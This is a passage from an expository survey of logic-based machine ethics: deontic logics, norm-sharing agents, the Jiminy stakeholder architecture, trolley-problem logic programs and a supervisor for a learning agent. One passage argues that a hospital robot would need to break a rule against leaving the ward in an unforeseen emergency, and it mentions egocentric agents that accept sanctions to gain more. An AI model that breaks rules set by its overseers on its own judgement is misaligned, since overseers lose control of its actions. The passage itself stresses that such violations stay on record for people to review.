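In the robot's theory, r4 states the duty that follows a violation as a separate rule. Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, introduced the operator ⊗ to combine a duty with its fallback. The hospital could replace r1 and r4 with a single rule:

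corridor ⇒ O(¬wait) ⊗ O(report)

The robot's first duty is to avoid waiting. If that duty is in force and the robot breaks it, the robot must report. This *compensation chain* gives the same verdicts as before in all five situations. A chain can be longer, and each further duty comes into force only when the robot has broken all the earlier ones. The first duty remains in force after the robot breaks it, so waiting still counts as a violation.

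Ordinary logic has no good substitute for ⊗. In propositional logic, "do not wait, or, if you wait, report it" is equivalent to "do not wait or report it", which does not show that not waiting is better. Governatori and Rotolo therefore describe a chain as a disjunction in which the order matters.

Statutes often contain rules with exceptions. Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 forbids credit activities without a licence and, in the same section, sets a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. Governatori and colleagues write the prohibition and penalty as a chain, and add a stronger rule that permits the activity for licence holders.

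Governatori and colleagues also use an invoice to show how a chain changes whether someone counts as complying. A customer must pay within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else pay 10%. Suppose she misses the first two opportunities and pays with 10% interest. If these duties are written as three separate rules, she has broken two of them, but if they are written as one chain, she has complied with the contract, though less well than if she had paid on time. They think the second verdict fits the law better.

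That is reasonable for an invoice but less so for a robot in a corridor. Under the chain, a robot that blocked the corridor every day and reported itself every time would count as complying with the rule. Governatori and Rotolo accept that a person under such a norm can either obey or take the sanction, though they rank obedience higher. A designer should therefore use a chain only when the fallback makes up for the violation, and otherwise keep a separate rule like r4.

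The designer also needs to know what counts as breaking a duty. In the 2012 version of the logic, a duty in a chain counts as broken if the facts do not include its fulfilment, so a customer without a recorded payment owes interest. In the 2022 version, the duty counts as broken only if there is a proof from the theory that the person did the opposite. Under the older definition, a robot with a duty to move would have to report a violation whenever faulty sensors failed to confirm that it was moving.

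Chains also help with duties that conflict only because of circumstances. Governatori and Mullins discuss a shipping company that planned to use a separate ship for each of two contracts, but one of the ships sank. They argue that both obligations remained in force and that the company owed damages for whichever contract it did not fulfil. The court did order the company to pay.

We can treat Ross's accident in the same way, with one rule for O(keep the appointment) ⊗ O(apologise) and another for O(help). The logic compares only rules with directly opposite conclusions, so it proves both duties. If you stop to help, it also proves that you should apologise, but the missed appointment is a violation in this logic, whereas Ross did not consider it one. The logic also does not determine which duty you should fulfil.

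### The pragmatic oddity

Suppose you have broken a promise, and the rule is:

promised ⇒ O(keep) ⊗ O(apologise)

The facts are promised and ¬keep, meaning that you made a promise and did not keep it. The theory proves O(apologise) and also O(keep), because breaking a duty does not cancel it. If any two obligations can be joined, you have a joint duty to keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it, which is an example of the *pragmatic oddity* that Prakken and Sergot described.

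Forbidding all joint duties would be too drastic, as van Fraassen's example about honouring your parents showed. Governatori and colleagues argued in 2022 that the two separate duties in the promise case are unobjectionable, and that the problem is the joint duty, which nobody can fulfil. They allow O(A ∧ B) only if neither duty depends on a violation of the other. The test has three steps:

1. Check that the theory proves O(A) and O(B) separately.
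2. Delete ¬B from the facts, along with every rule that concludes ¬B, and check that the theory still proves O(A).
3. Restore the theory, then delete ¬A and every rule that concludes it, and check that the theory still proves O(B).

Let A be keeping the promise and B apologising. The duty to keep the promise survives step 2. In step 3 we delete ¬keep, so the theory no longer contains a violation. The chain then stops at its first element and we can no longer derive O(apologise), so the logic rejects the joint duty to keep the promise and apologise.

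Suppose you were also rude to your friend yesterday, and another rule requires an apology for rudeness. O(apologise) then survives step 3 because it no longer depends on the broken promise. The joint duty holds, which is reasonable because you ought to have kept your promise and you also owe her an apology for being rude.

An earlier version of the solution rejected the joint duty if the violation appeared before the duty to apologise in a proof. In the example with the rude remark, the answer then depended on which proof someone happened to write down, a problem the deletion test avoids.

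### Speed and its price

Governatori and colleagues proved that finding every obligation and strong permission in a theory takes time proportional to the theory's size. They measure size as the number of rules plus the number of times a statement or its negation occurs. Their algorithm starts from the facts, removes conditions that hold and discards rules whose conditions fail. When a rule has no conditions left, the algorithm checks the opposing rules and records a verdict. Each removal leaves less work for later, which keeps the total time proportional to size.

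Joint duties take longer to compute because the deletion test repeats the computation for the separate duties. The time is still polynomial as long as the program checks only the joint duties that appear in the rules. Checking every combination would be impractical, since *n* statements have 2ⁿ combinations.

The main program for this logic is SPINdle, an open-source theorem prover written in Java. Lam and Governatori report in *The making of SPINdle* that it can handle theories with over a million rules. A designer can run it alone or build it into another program, as Neufeld and colleagues did to supervise a learning agent. Its log shows whether each rule applied, was defeated or had no effect, so a person can trace a verdict to the rules behind it. Programmers have since ported it to Racket and Rust, according to the Spindle-Rust documentation.

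This speed depends on a simple language. The logic is *propositional*, so its rules have no variables to stand for robots or corridors. A hospital with ten robots and fifty corridors would need 500 copies of r1, or a program that generates the relevant copies for each situation. Reasoning time is proportional to the size of this expanded theory, which can be much larger than the rulebook people wrote. Numbers and dates also need special treatment. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues describe Houdini, another Java reasoner for defeasible logic, as a first step towards a system that would handle obligations, amounts, dates and durations.

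The conclusion of a rule also cannot contain "or". This prevents Alf Ross's puzzle, in which a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, because O(post ∨ burn) cannot be written. But it also means the logic cannot express van Fraassen's duty to honour your father or your mother. The logic does not automatically extend a duty to everything the duty entails. If camping on the street is always forbidden, someone has to state separately that camping there on a Thursday is forbidden. Governatori and Mullins suggest a general rule for such inferences that can have exceptions, so that a specific permission to camp on Tuesdays would override it.

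People also have to supply the priorities. The logic guarantees that no action is both obligatory and forbidden, but only if the facts are consistent and the priorities contain no circle, such as r1 > r2 and r2 > r1. It does not guarantee that the ranking is sensible. If someone accidentally reversed the priority between r2 and r3, the theory would yield a valid proof that the robot may block the fire door for a stretcher.

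Finally, the logic does not weigh reasons by degree. As in Knoks's version of Horty's logic, several weaker reasons cannot together outweigh a stronger one. Teamwork among rules does not help, because each opposing rule must still be weaker than some single rule on the other side. The clauses that MedEthEx learned at least distinguish slight from severe harm. A designer can add that distinction to a defeasible theory by making "severe harm" a separate fact, but then someone has to do part of the weighing beforehand by deciding which harms are severe.

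## Norm systems shared by several agents

The hospital robot's theory had one author and applied to one robot. In a real hospital, managers write rules, nurses give orders, and the law adds requirements. Many people and machines have to take account of the same rules and of one another. Researchers who model such groups treat norms as objects that an agent can know, follow, break or change. Standard deontic logic does not represent these objects, because its formulas describe what ought to be the case and not the rules that people have issued.

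### Can a norm be true?

Logic is usually about which truths follow from other truths. The order "John, leave the room!" is neither true nor false, so it seems that it cannot be a premise or a conclusion, or contradict another order. Yet people reason from orders and rules all the time. Philosophers call this problem *Jørgensen's dilemma*.

In *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges*, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) describe the usual solution, which is to distinguish norms from statements about norms. The statement "John ought to leave the room" is true if someone with authority has ordered him to leave, and false otherwise. Standard deontic logic deals with statements of this kind, but their truth in it depends on ideal worlds, and the model doesn't include the order. In 1999 the logician David Makinson asked how to rebuild deontic logic around norms that are neither true nor false.

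A program that stores only John's obligation cannot determine who imposed it, or which duties would remain if someone repealed a rule. Changing a rulebook also differs from changing one's beliefs. Broersen and colleagues point out that it can be reasonable to add every norm an authority issues to a rulebook, but a person should not accept every new claim. If a new norm clashes with an old one, the authority may be able to amend the old norm instead of deleting it.

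### Input/output logic

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced *input/output logic* in 2000. It represents a norm as a pair (a, x), meaning "if a is the case, x ought to be the case". The pair has no truth value. The logic takes facts as input and returns obligations as output. The statement O(x), meaning "x is obligatory", is true if x is in the output.

New pairs follow from the given ones by these rules:

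- *Strengthening the input:* from (a, x), derive (a ∧ b, x).
- *Weakening the output:* from (a, x), derive (a, y) for any y that x implies.
- *And:* from (a, x) and (a, y), derive (a, x ∧ y).
- *Or:* from (a, x) and (b, x), derive (a ∨ b, x).
- *Chaining:* from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y), derive (a, y).

The basic version, *simple-minded output*, uses only the first three rules. Adding Or allows reasoning by cases. If visitors must wear a badge in the pharmacy and in the laboratory, and you know a visitor is in one of the two, you can conclude that he must wear a badge. Adding chaining instead gives *reusable output*, in which one obligation can trigger another. None of these rules turns a fact a into the norm (a, a), so in these versions a fact does not become an obligation merely by being true.

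An example from Makinson shows what chaining does when there are two agents. John owes Peter $1,000, and if John pays, Peter must give him a receipt. We add a deadline and a norm against false receipts. Let d stand for "John is in debt to Peter", p for "John pays by Friday" and r for "Peter gives John a receipt". The norms are (d, p), (p, r) and (¬p, ¬r).

| Facts | Simple-minded output | Reusable output |
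|---|---|---|
| d | p | p, r |
| d, p | p, r | p, r |
| d, ¬p | p, ¬r | A contradiction, so everything |

In the first row, John has not yet paid, but under reusable output Peter already has an unconditional duty to give him a receipt. This deontic detachment was defensible for Chisholm's Jones, who controlled both the visit and the phone call, but Peter does not control whether John pays. The logician Olde Loohuis argued that assuming other people will comply reflects life in a responsible world, but if Peter acts on that assumption, he may sign a receipt for money he never receives.

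In the last row, Friday has passed without payment. The three norms have the same structure as Chisholm's puzzle, and reusable output breaks down in the same way. Makinson and van der Torre therefore added a *constraint*:

1. Find the sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts.
2. Keep those to which no further norm can be added without losing consistency.
3. Accept only the obligations that all the remaining sets produce.

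Any set containing (d, p) outputs p, which contradicts the fact that John did not pay by Friday (¬p). This leaves only the set {(p, r), (¬p, ¬r)}, which outputs ¬r, so Peter must not give a receipt. The output omits the duty to pay by Friday because John can no longer fulfil it. A program that has to penalise late payment must therefore also keep the unconstrained simple-minded output, which still contains p, and compare it with what John did.

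The constraint also keeps a conflict between norms from making everything obligatory. In Ross's accident, the norms are (promised, k) and (hurt, h), where k means keeping the appointment and h means helping, and the facts include that you cannot do both. Two sets remain, each containing one norm. The only obligation they share is k ∨ h, so you ought to do one or the other, as in one of Horty's logics. To conclude that you ought to help, you still need a priority between the norms.

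### What counts as what

The rule against stealing is a *regulative norm*, since it forbids something. To apply it, a system must be able to classify actions as stealing, but a shop's camera records only physical events, such as a man putting a bottle in his coat and walking past the till. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, classifies these events with a *constitutive norm*, under which taking an item and leaving without paying counts as stealing unless the person is the shop's manager. The philosopher John Searle gave such norms the general form "X counts as Y in context C". They specify when *brute facts*, such as the man's movements, count as *institutional facts*, such as a theft.

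Without a link between physical movements and the concept of stealing, a program could hold the rule against stealing and never apply it. Writing a separate prohibition for each sequence of movements would soon produce an unmanageable list. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of marriage, where one group of norms defines how people get married and another sets out the resulting rights and duties. With five ways to marry and twenty consequences, the intermediate concept of marriage would reduce a hundred rules to twenty-five.

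A constitutive norm should apply to what has happened, not to what ought to happen. Suppose registering a company in Norway counts as doing business there legally. A company that ought to register but has not is not yet doing business legally. Liao and colleagues therefore apply constitutive norms only to facts and to institutional facts already derived from them.

The logician Davide Grossi argued that regulative norms may be a special case of constitutive ones, since "you ought to pay" can be expressed as "not paying counts as a violation". A monitor then has only one kind of rule to apply. Under either formulation, two people who agree that blasphemy is forbidden may still disagree about whether a particular joke counts as blasphemy, and so about whether there is a violation to report.

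### Agents that can break the rules

In a *normative multi-agent system*, several agents share explicitly represented norms and can decide whether to follow them. According to Pigozzi and van der Torre, the system also specifies how far the agents may change those norms. The norms are part of the agents' environment, but agents can violate them. Unlike a locked door, which makes entry impossible, a "no entry" rule can be enforced only if someone notices a breach and responds.

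A norm can require one agent to respond to another's violation. A hospital might require a supervisor to suspend any robot that blocks a fire door, and forbid the supervisor to suspend one that keeps it clear. These rules have the structure of Chisholm's puzzle, with the duties divided between two agents. Dividing them makes the sanction easier to describe, but the supervisor can also break the rules.

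Some norms hardly need sanctions. Horty describes two drivers heading towards each other who will collide unless exactly one of them swerves. If neither knows what the other will do, neither option is better, so on one account Horty considers, neither driver has a duty to swerve or to drive on. With a shared norm, such as "the driver going downhill gives way", each driver knows what to do and has good reason to do it. When a norm requires people to act against their own interests, sanctions make their behaviour more predictable.

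The BOID architecture, developed by Broersen and others in the early 2000s, models how an agent chooses between its duties and its own interests. The name stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, each represented by a set of rules. The agent applies the rules in order of priority and skips any rule whose conclusion contradicts what it has already concluded. Its conclusions determine its goals.

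Suppose John is obliged to repay Peter and wants to go on holiday, but believes that he cannot afford both. If his obligations have priority over his desires, he first concludes that he will repay Peter. His belief then rules out the holiday, so he skips the rule that expresses that desire. If his desires have priority, he plans the holiday and does not repay Peter. Intentions are decisions he has already made, and giving them high priority makes him stick to earlier plans. Broersen and colleagues call an agent that gives priority to norms *benevolent* and one that does not *egocentric*.

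A benevolent agent in this sense is not always a good one. Suppose a hospital forbids its robot to leave the ward, and a patient collapses just outside the door. If the rule is the only obligation that applies, a benevolent robot stays where it is. The designer can add exceptions only for emergencies that someone has foreseen. In an emergency with no exception, a good agent would have to break the rule, as a good nurse would.

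Unlike an exception, a justified violation remains on record, so people can review it and judge whether the reason was good enough. Review matters because an agent that is free to break rules for good reasons may also break them for bad ones. An egocentric agent, for example, may accept the sanction whenever it gains more by breaking the rule.

An agent that can break norms also has to decide how far to trust itself. In an example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, but he will keep putting it off if he agrees to do it. Horty gives a value of 10 to accepting and writing the review, 5 to declining, and 0 to accepting and never writing it. The professor ought to accept if we consider what he could do, but decline if we consider what he will do. Machines often have a known failure rate, and with these values,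 accepting has the higher expected value only if the agent would complete the task more than half the time.

### The smart home and its advisers

So far the agents have shared a single set of norms, but in the *Jiminy* architecture each group with a stake in a machine's behaviour supplies its own. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) introduced the architecture with the example of a smart home that monitors air quality and detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police.

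| Stakeholder | Norms |
|---|---|
| Family | A child smoking marijuana counts as bad behaviour. If a child behaves badly, alert the parents. If the parents have been alerted, do not alert the police. |
| Manufacturer | Do good to customers. Obey the law. To do good to customers, do not report them to the police unless the law requires it. |
| Law | A minor smoking marijuana counts as illegal behaviour. If there is illegal behaviour, alert the police. |

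The teenager adds that smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal behaviour. The house combines these statements with its observations to build five arguments.

| Argument | Source | Conclusion | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Do not alert the police | B |
| B | Law | Alert the police | A, C |
| C | Manufacturer | Do not alert the police | B |
| D | Teenager | Medical use does not count as illegal | B |
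| E | House's observations | The smoking is recreational | D |

A and C attack B by contradicting its conclusion. D *undercuts* B by breaking the link between smoking and illegal behaviour. E contradicts the assumption D depends on.

An *argumentation framework*, introduced by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung in 1995, is a set of arguments together with a list of which ones attack which. It does not represent what the arguments are about. A set of arguments is *admissible* if no member attacks another and the set counterattacks every argument that attacks one of its members. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set.

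Nothing attacks E, so E belongs to every preferred extension. E attacks D, so D belongs to none. The remaining conflict is between B and both A and C, which gives two preferred extensions, {B, E} and {A, C, E}. The house should alert the police according to the first and should not according to the second.

The outcome depends on the observation about recreational use. Without E, nothing would attack D, and D would defeat B. The only preferred extension would then be {A, C, D}, and the police would not be informed. The framework handles the dispute correctly once it has the facts, but an air sensor cannot easily determine why someone is smoking.

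The framework also loses some of the norms' content. The manufacturer's rule against reporting customers makes an exception where the law requires a report, and according to B, the law requires one here. One would therefore expect B to prevail over C, but in the example they attack each other and neither has priority.

### Settling what the arguments leave open

To choose between the two extensions, Liao and colleagues attached values to the norms in 2018 and ranked the values from most to least important: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health. They considered two ways of comparing sets of values. With this ranking, the first amounts to comparing the most important value in each set. The law's argument includes legality, so the house alerts the police. The second amounts to comparing the least important values. Both sets include health, which ranks last, so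 they tie and the comparison doesn't determine what the house should do.

The verdict therefore depends on both the ranking and the method of comparison. Under the method that gives an answer, swapping legality and responsibility at the top of the ranking would reverse the verdict, so only the parents would hear about the marijuana.

By 2023, Liao and colleagues had dropped the fixed ranking of values because people may not agree on one. Their revised system looks for a conflict between obligations at four levels and can stop at the first level without one:

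1. Work out what each stakeholder's norms recommend separately.
2. Put all the stakeholders' arguments into one framework, where some may defeat others.
3. Merge the norms, so that a single argument can combine norms from different stakeholders.
4. Apply Jiminy's own rules, which state whose norms take precedence in which circumstances.

A smart speaker that has recorded evidence of a threat to many lives illustrates these levels. Its user wants privacy but also wants such threats reported, the manufacturer wants to collect data without permission, and legal norms also apply. The second level leaves two preferred extensions. At the third level, the manufacturer's norm that its registration counts as doing business legally in Norway combines with a legal norm that such businesses must follow the EU's data protection regulation. This produces a new argument and a third extension, so merging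 the norms makes the disagreement worse. In a variant where the law instead permits the speaker not to protect privacy, the third level resolves the conflict, because permissions act as exceptions that override obligations.

Jiminy resolves the original case at the fourth level. Its rules rank the law above the manufacturer if the device collects data, and above the user if there is a serious threat. The speaker must then obey the law, follow the data protection regulation and report the threat, but it has no duty to protect its user's privacy. It seems odd to follow a data protection law while giving up privacy. The result depends partly on a hand-written list of conflicts, in which protecting privacy is incompatible with obeying the law.

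Another of Jiminy's rules ranks the user above the law when there is no serious threat. If the smart home used this rule, the parents' argument would defeat the law's, and the house would not alert the police. Under the 2018 ranking of values, the comparison that gave an answer had the house alert the police.

Jiminy can explain either result by tracing the attacks. The house could report that it alerted the police because the smoking counted as illegal behaviour, its observations defeated the claim of medical use, and a stated ranking placed the law above the family's objection. A parent who disagreed would know which step to challenge.

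### Whose norms count?

Liao and colleagues argue that no single stakeholder should define a machine's morality, since the result would favour that stakeholder. They also reject majority voting and always putting the law first. They doubt that anyone would buy a device that reports every offence its user commits, though a company could build one. People already live with laws that the authorities do not always enforce, and a house that literally applied the norm "if there is illegal behaviour, alert the police" would remove that leniency.

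Someone must still decide who counts as a stakeholder. In the smart home, the teenager has the most to lose but supplies only one claim, as part of the family's norms. A visiting friend would have no say. The same person can also want different things in different roles. For example, people would prefer other people's cars to sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, but would rather not buy such a car.

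The ranking is a harder problem because it decides the cases where the stakeholders cannot agree. The 2023 system prevents stakeholders from using their disputed claims to trigger a rule in their own favour, but it takes the rules as given. In 2018 Liao and colleagues expected certification authorities to set the order of values when they approved a product, and suggested that users could set it for less critical devices. A public body would then set the order for a car, while the parents would set it for a smart home, even though they are a party to the dispute.

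They also identified a fairness problem in how stakeholders supply their norms. Whoever writes last can see everyone else's norms and adapt their own to win. Publishing all the norms allows public scrutiny but makes this easier. Alcaraz, who combines Jiminy with a reinforcement-learning agent, adds that a manufacturer may not want to reveal the reasons behind its norms, because those reasons could expose how a product works or what the manufacturer has agreed with other companies.

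The number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially from one level to the next, so Liao and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should start with the first level and use the best recommendation it has when time runs out. In an emergency, the car might never reach the level at which the agreed ranking applies. Alcaraz notes that Jiminy evaluates actions only before the agent carries them out and can't handle uncertainty. The house must treat the smoking as either recreational or medical, even if its sensor data suggest that one is only slightly more likely than the other.

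## Ethical reasoning with logic programs and theorem provers

The stakeholders in the smart home could argue about whether to alert the police without working out what the alert would lead to. Many moral judgements, however, depend on an action's consequences, and on whether a harm is a side effect of the action or the means of achieving its goal. Researchers have automated these judgements with two kinds of software. A *theorem prover* searches for a proof of a statement, such as that a written ethical code permits an action. A *logic program* is a list of facts and if–then rules from which a computer derives conclusions.

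### Proving what a robot may do

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed controlling robots with ethical codes written in deontic logic. Bringsjord and his colleagues used the Athena theorem prover to encode Horty's logic of what several agents ought to do, according to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020).

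In an example from Bringsjord and colleagues, two machines look after two hospital patients, one who depends on life support and one who needs expensive pain medication. The machines could end the first patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and could delay the second patient's medication to save money. The harshest code, a utilitarian one, leads to both actions, and the most benevolent code leads to neither. The researchers used Athena to query each candidate code and decide which one should govern the machines. These queries are useful because people might approve a code in general terms without noticing that it allows the machines to kill a patient. If a machine's reasoning fails, it should stop and ask a person, though a patient who needs pain medication would suffer while it waits.

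### The trolley problem as a logic program

Philippa Foot's trolley problem is a common test case for logic programs. A runaway train is about to kill five workmen. In one version, you can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person walking. In another, you can push an onlooker off a bridge into its path, which will kill him and stop the train. Most people accept switching the train but not pushing the onlooker, though each action kills one person and saves five.

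The *doctrine of double effect* explains the difference. It permits an action with a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

- The action is not wrong in itself.
- The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
- The agent intends only the good effect.
- The good effect is at least as great as the bad one.

Pereira and Saptawijaya chose this doctrine in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* because psychological and legal research had found that it consistently fits people's judgements. The program below is a much simplified version of one in Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia's *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015), with waiting added as an option. The arrow ← means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters stand for anything that fits.

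```
option(wait).      option(switch).      option(push).
deaths(wait, 5).   deaths(switch, 1).   deaths(push, 1).
causes(switch, walker_hit).   prevents(switch, five_hit).
causes(push, onlooker_hit).   prevents(onlooker_hit, five_hit).
bad(walker_hit).   bad(onlooker_hit).   bad(five_hit).

R1  forbidden(A) ← causes(A, E), bad(E), prevents(E, F), bad(F).
R2  forbidden(A) ← deaths(A, N), deaths(wait, M), N > M.
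R3  permitted(A) ← option(A), not forbidden(A).
```

R1 forbids using one harm to prevent another. Berreby and colleagues equate using something as a means with intending it, so R1 covers the second and third conditions. R2 covers the fourth. The first condition needs no rule because none of the options is wrong in itself. The "not" condition in R3 holds when the program cannot derive that A is forbidden.

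1. Pushing causes the collision with the onlooker. This collision is bad and prevents the collision with the five, so R1 forbids pushing.
2. The switch causes the collision with the walker, but that collision prevents nothing. The five survive because the train leaves the main track, whether or not anyone is on the other one. R1 does not apply.
3. The switch leads to one death and waiting to five, so R2 does not apply either. By R3, the switch is permitted.
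4. Waiting is also permitted. The program determines what you may do and does not oblige you to save anyone.

If we swap the numbers of people on the two tracks, R2 forbids the switch, as it does in the full program. A harder variation has a side track that loops back, so the train would reach the five if the walker's body did not stop it. The collision with the walker now prevents the one with the five, so R1 forbids the switch. Frances Kamm proposed a *doctrine of triple effect* for such cases, arguing that a rational agent need not intend the means to its end. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) formalised both doctrines in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* and simulated scenarios that psychologists had presented to people.

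### Deriving causes instead of stating them

Pereira and Saptawijaya's program first rules out intentional killing and then prefers the remaining options with better consequences. Berreby and colleagues object to how it identifies an intentional killing. One of its rules counts the men as saved by an intentional killing if a human body stops the train. Another rule labels the death in the switch case unintentional. The programmer has therefore already answered the moral question, and must answer it again for each new case.

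The short program above derives the verdict from causes, but someone still had to write down what causes and prevents what. Berreby and colleagues derive those relations too, using the *event calculus*, a logic for reasoning about how events change the world. Their program lists what each event requires and what it changes. A crash, for instance, requires the train and a person to be on the same section of track, and it stops the train and kills the person. The program then works out what happens after each action.

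The program identifies causes by following the chain of events that actually occurred. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have thrown his own rock if she hadn't. The program counts Suzy's throw as the cause because it is in that chain. A more obvious test for a cause is whether the effect would have happened without it. Suzy's throw fails that test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

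Prevention requires a separate definition because the prevented event never happens. In the program, one event prevents a second if it removes a condition the second needs, all the second's other conditions are met, and the second does not occur. The condition can be removed several steps before the second event would have occurred, as when the switch takes the train off the main track long before it would have reached the workmen. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) develops a fuller account of causation for such programs.

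A person can check the derivation step by step. In the published output for the switch case, the train moves forward on the main track at the same moment as it moves to the side track, so it is in two places for one time step. This error does not change the verdict, but a similar one might in another case.

### The same facts under different theories

Because the facts are separate from the ethical rules, we can keep the facts and replace R1 and R2. For act utilitarianism, a single rule forbids any option that leads to more deaths than another option:

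```
forbidden(A) ← deaths(A, N), deaths(B, M), N > M.
```

For a ban on causing death, we use this rule instead:

```
forbidden(A) ← causes(A, E), bad(E).
```

| Theory | Wait | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Act utilitarianism | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Ban on causing death | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, compared eight principles in this way. Their framework has separate models of actions, causes, *the Good* (what makes an outcome valuable) and *the Right* (which actions are permissible). In their example, a doctor can give 100 patients one of three experimental treatments. With the third, Gamma, 50 patients are cured, but 30 of them recover only because they receive organs from the 30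 who die.

| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Patients killed | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Patients unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Benefits must not be smaller than costs | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Act utilitarianism | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Ban on killing | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

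These verdicts come from counting each cure as +1 and each death as −1, which gives totals of −5, 5 and 20. The doctrine of double effect rules out Alpha because it does more harm than good, and Gamma because some of the cures depend on the deaths.

Berreby and colleagues then changed only the model of the Good, basing it on the right to life. Every patient who survives now counts as +1, even if the treatment did nothing, so the totals become 60, 50 and 40. Act utilitarianism now permits only Alpha instead of only Gamma. Two utilitarian doctors could therefore agree on every fact and still choose different treatments, and they could use the framework to see that they disagree about what to count as good.

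A comparison like this is fair only if the program represents each ethical principle accurately. To represent Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means, the program forbids any action that affects someone when that effect is not the action's aim. This rule forbids all three treatments. Unlike Kant's principle, it would also forbid a harmless drug that cured 99 patients and did nothing for the hundredth, because leaving him ill is not the aim. Berreby and colleagues say that their translation is only one of many possible ones, and the rule is at least short enough to make the problem easy to find.

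The framework also does not determine which theory to follow. Counting how many principles permit each treatment would not settle the choice, because Beta and Gamma tie at four out of eight when cures are the measure of good. The count also depends on which principles are included, and five of these eight are consequentialist. Choosing the theory whose verdicts seem right to us would mean relying on our intuitions about cases, which Hooker and Kim consider unreliable.

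Designers can also vary the logic. The LogiKEy framework embeds many deontic logics in a single prover for higher-order logic, which is expressive enough to define them. This helps a designer see whether a conclusion depends on the norms or, as in Chisholm's example of Jones, on the choice of logic.

### What researchers had built and tested

Berreby and colleagues illustrated their framework with one worked case, which was normal for the field. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 48 machines, some of which existed only as descriptions detailed enough to implement. Logical reasoning was the most common technique, and only about a tenth of the papers relied purely on learning. Few papers included source code. About three-quarters of the machines needed a person to prepare their input in some way.

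More than half of the surveyed papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest used tests or formal proofs in about equal numbers. The survey lists Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's system under proofs, Berreby and colleagues' under example scenarios, and Pereira and Saptawijaya's under *face validity*, which means the results looked reasonable.

Proofs and tests provide different kinds of evidence. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes how Dennis and colleagues rebuilt a robot component that simulates the outcomes of possible actions and selects the most ethical one. They verified it with a *model checker*, software that exhaustively checks whether a system meets its specification. Model checking can show that the robot follows its rules, but not that the rules are good. The Andersons' comparison with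 ethicists gives some evidence of whether the rules are good, though the test was lenient. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks for comparing machines with one another.

A later review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, covers only reinforcement learning. They searched for work published before 4 January 2024, got 605 results, and kept 62 papers according to their introduction, or 48 according to their description of the method. The teams behind these papers rarely used the same test setting, and they generally compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics, not with a rival approach. Vishwanath and colleagues noted that earlier reviews of machine ethics stopped at 2020, so neither those reviews nor this one shows how many logic-based systems researchers had built since then.

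### Small cases described in advance

The usual objection to these programs is that their designers choose a small case and describe it in terms that already settle most of the question. In Berreby and colleagues' trolley program, the agent must either push an onlooker or switch the train. Waiting is not an option, so choosing to switch does not show that switching is better than leaving the train alone. The program's facts also guarantee that the onlooker's body will stop the train, which nobody on a real bridge could know.

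In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi used inductive logic programming, the Andersons' method, to teach a program that it is unethical to sell a product with a sensitive but irrelevant slogan, such as "environmentally friendly". The program learned this rule from five examples but, as with the Andersons' scores, a person still had to judge first whether each slogan was sensitive and whether it was relevant.

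A defender can argue that small cases are meant to clarify ethical theories, much as thought experiments do. Berreby and colleagues found that they could not state the doctrine of double effect properly without defining causing and preventing separately, a distinction that prose discussions can easily blur. This is a good defence of the programs as philosophy, but a hospital robot needs to do more than clarify a theory.

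The defender can point out that, in practice, the general rules about events, causes and duties carry over from case to case, so a designer only has to describe the new situation, which is manageable in a narrow domain. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that runaway trolleys are very rare and that people largely agree about how to act in many everyday situations. A robot that only delivers medicine may need a few dozen kinds of fact, and its designers can leave dilemmas to the staff. But this defence does not extend to a general-purpose assistant, whose users can bring it any situation.

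The remaining option is to get the facts from another system. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord designed their double-effect layer to check an existing AI system of any architecture, including a deep neural network, if the system exposes a few parameters of its model. They sketched how to apply it to a planner, which suits the method because it already lists its goals and the effects of each action. A neural network usually contains no such list, so someone has to infer its goals and the effects it predicts. If that person records a harm as a side effect when it is a means to the goal, R1 will not apply, and the program may permit the action through a valid derivation.

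## A supervisor that filters a trained agent's actions

Checking a learned system against written norms is easier when the facts are already available, as in a computer game, where the program stores the position of every object. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) uses Pac-Man to test a module that applies defeasible deontic logic to an agent that has already learned to play. Before each move, this *normative supervisor* removes the actions that the norms forbid, and the agent's policy chooses among the rest. Because forbidden actions are removed rather than penalized, the agent cannot choose them for the sake of a larger reward.

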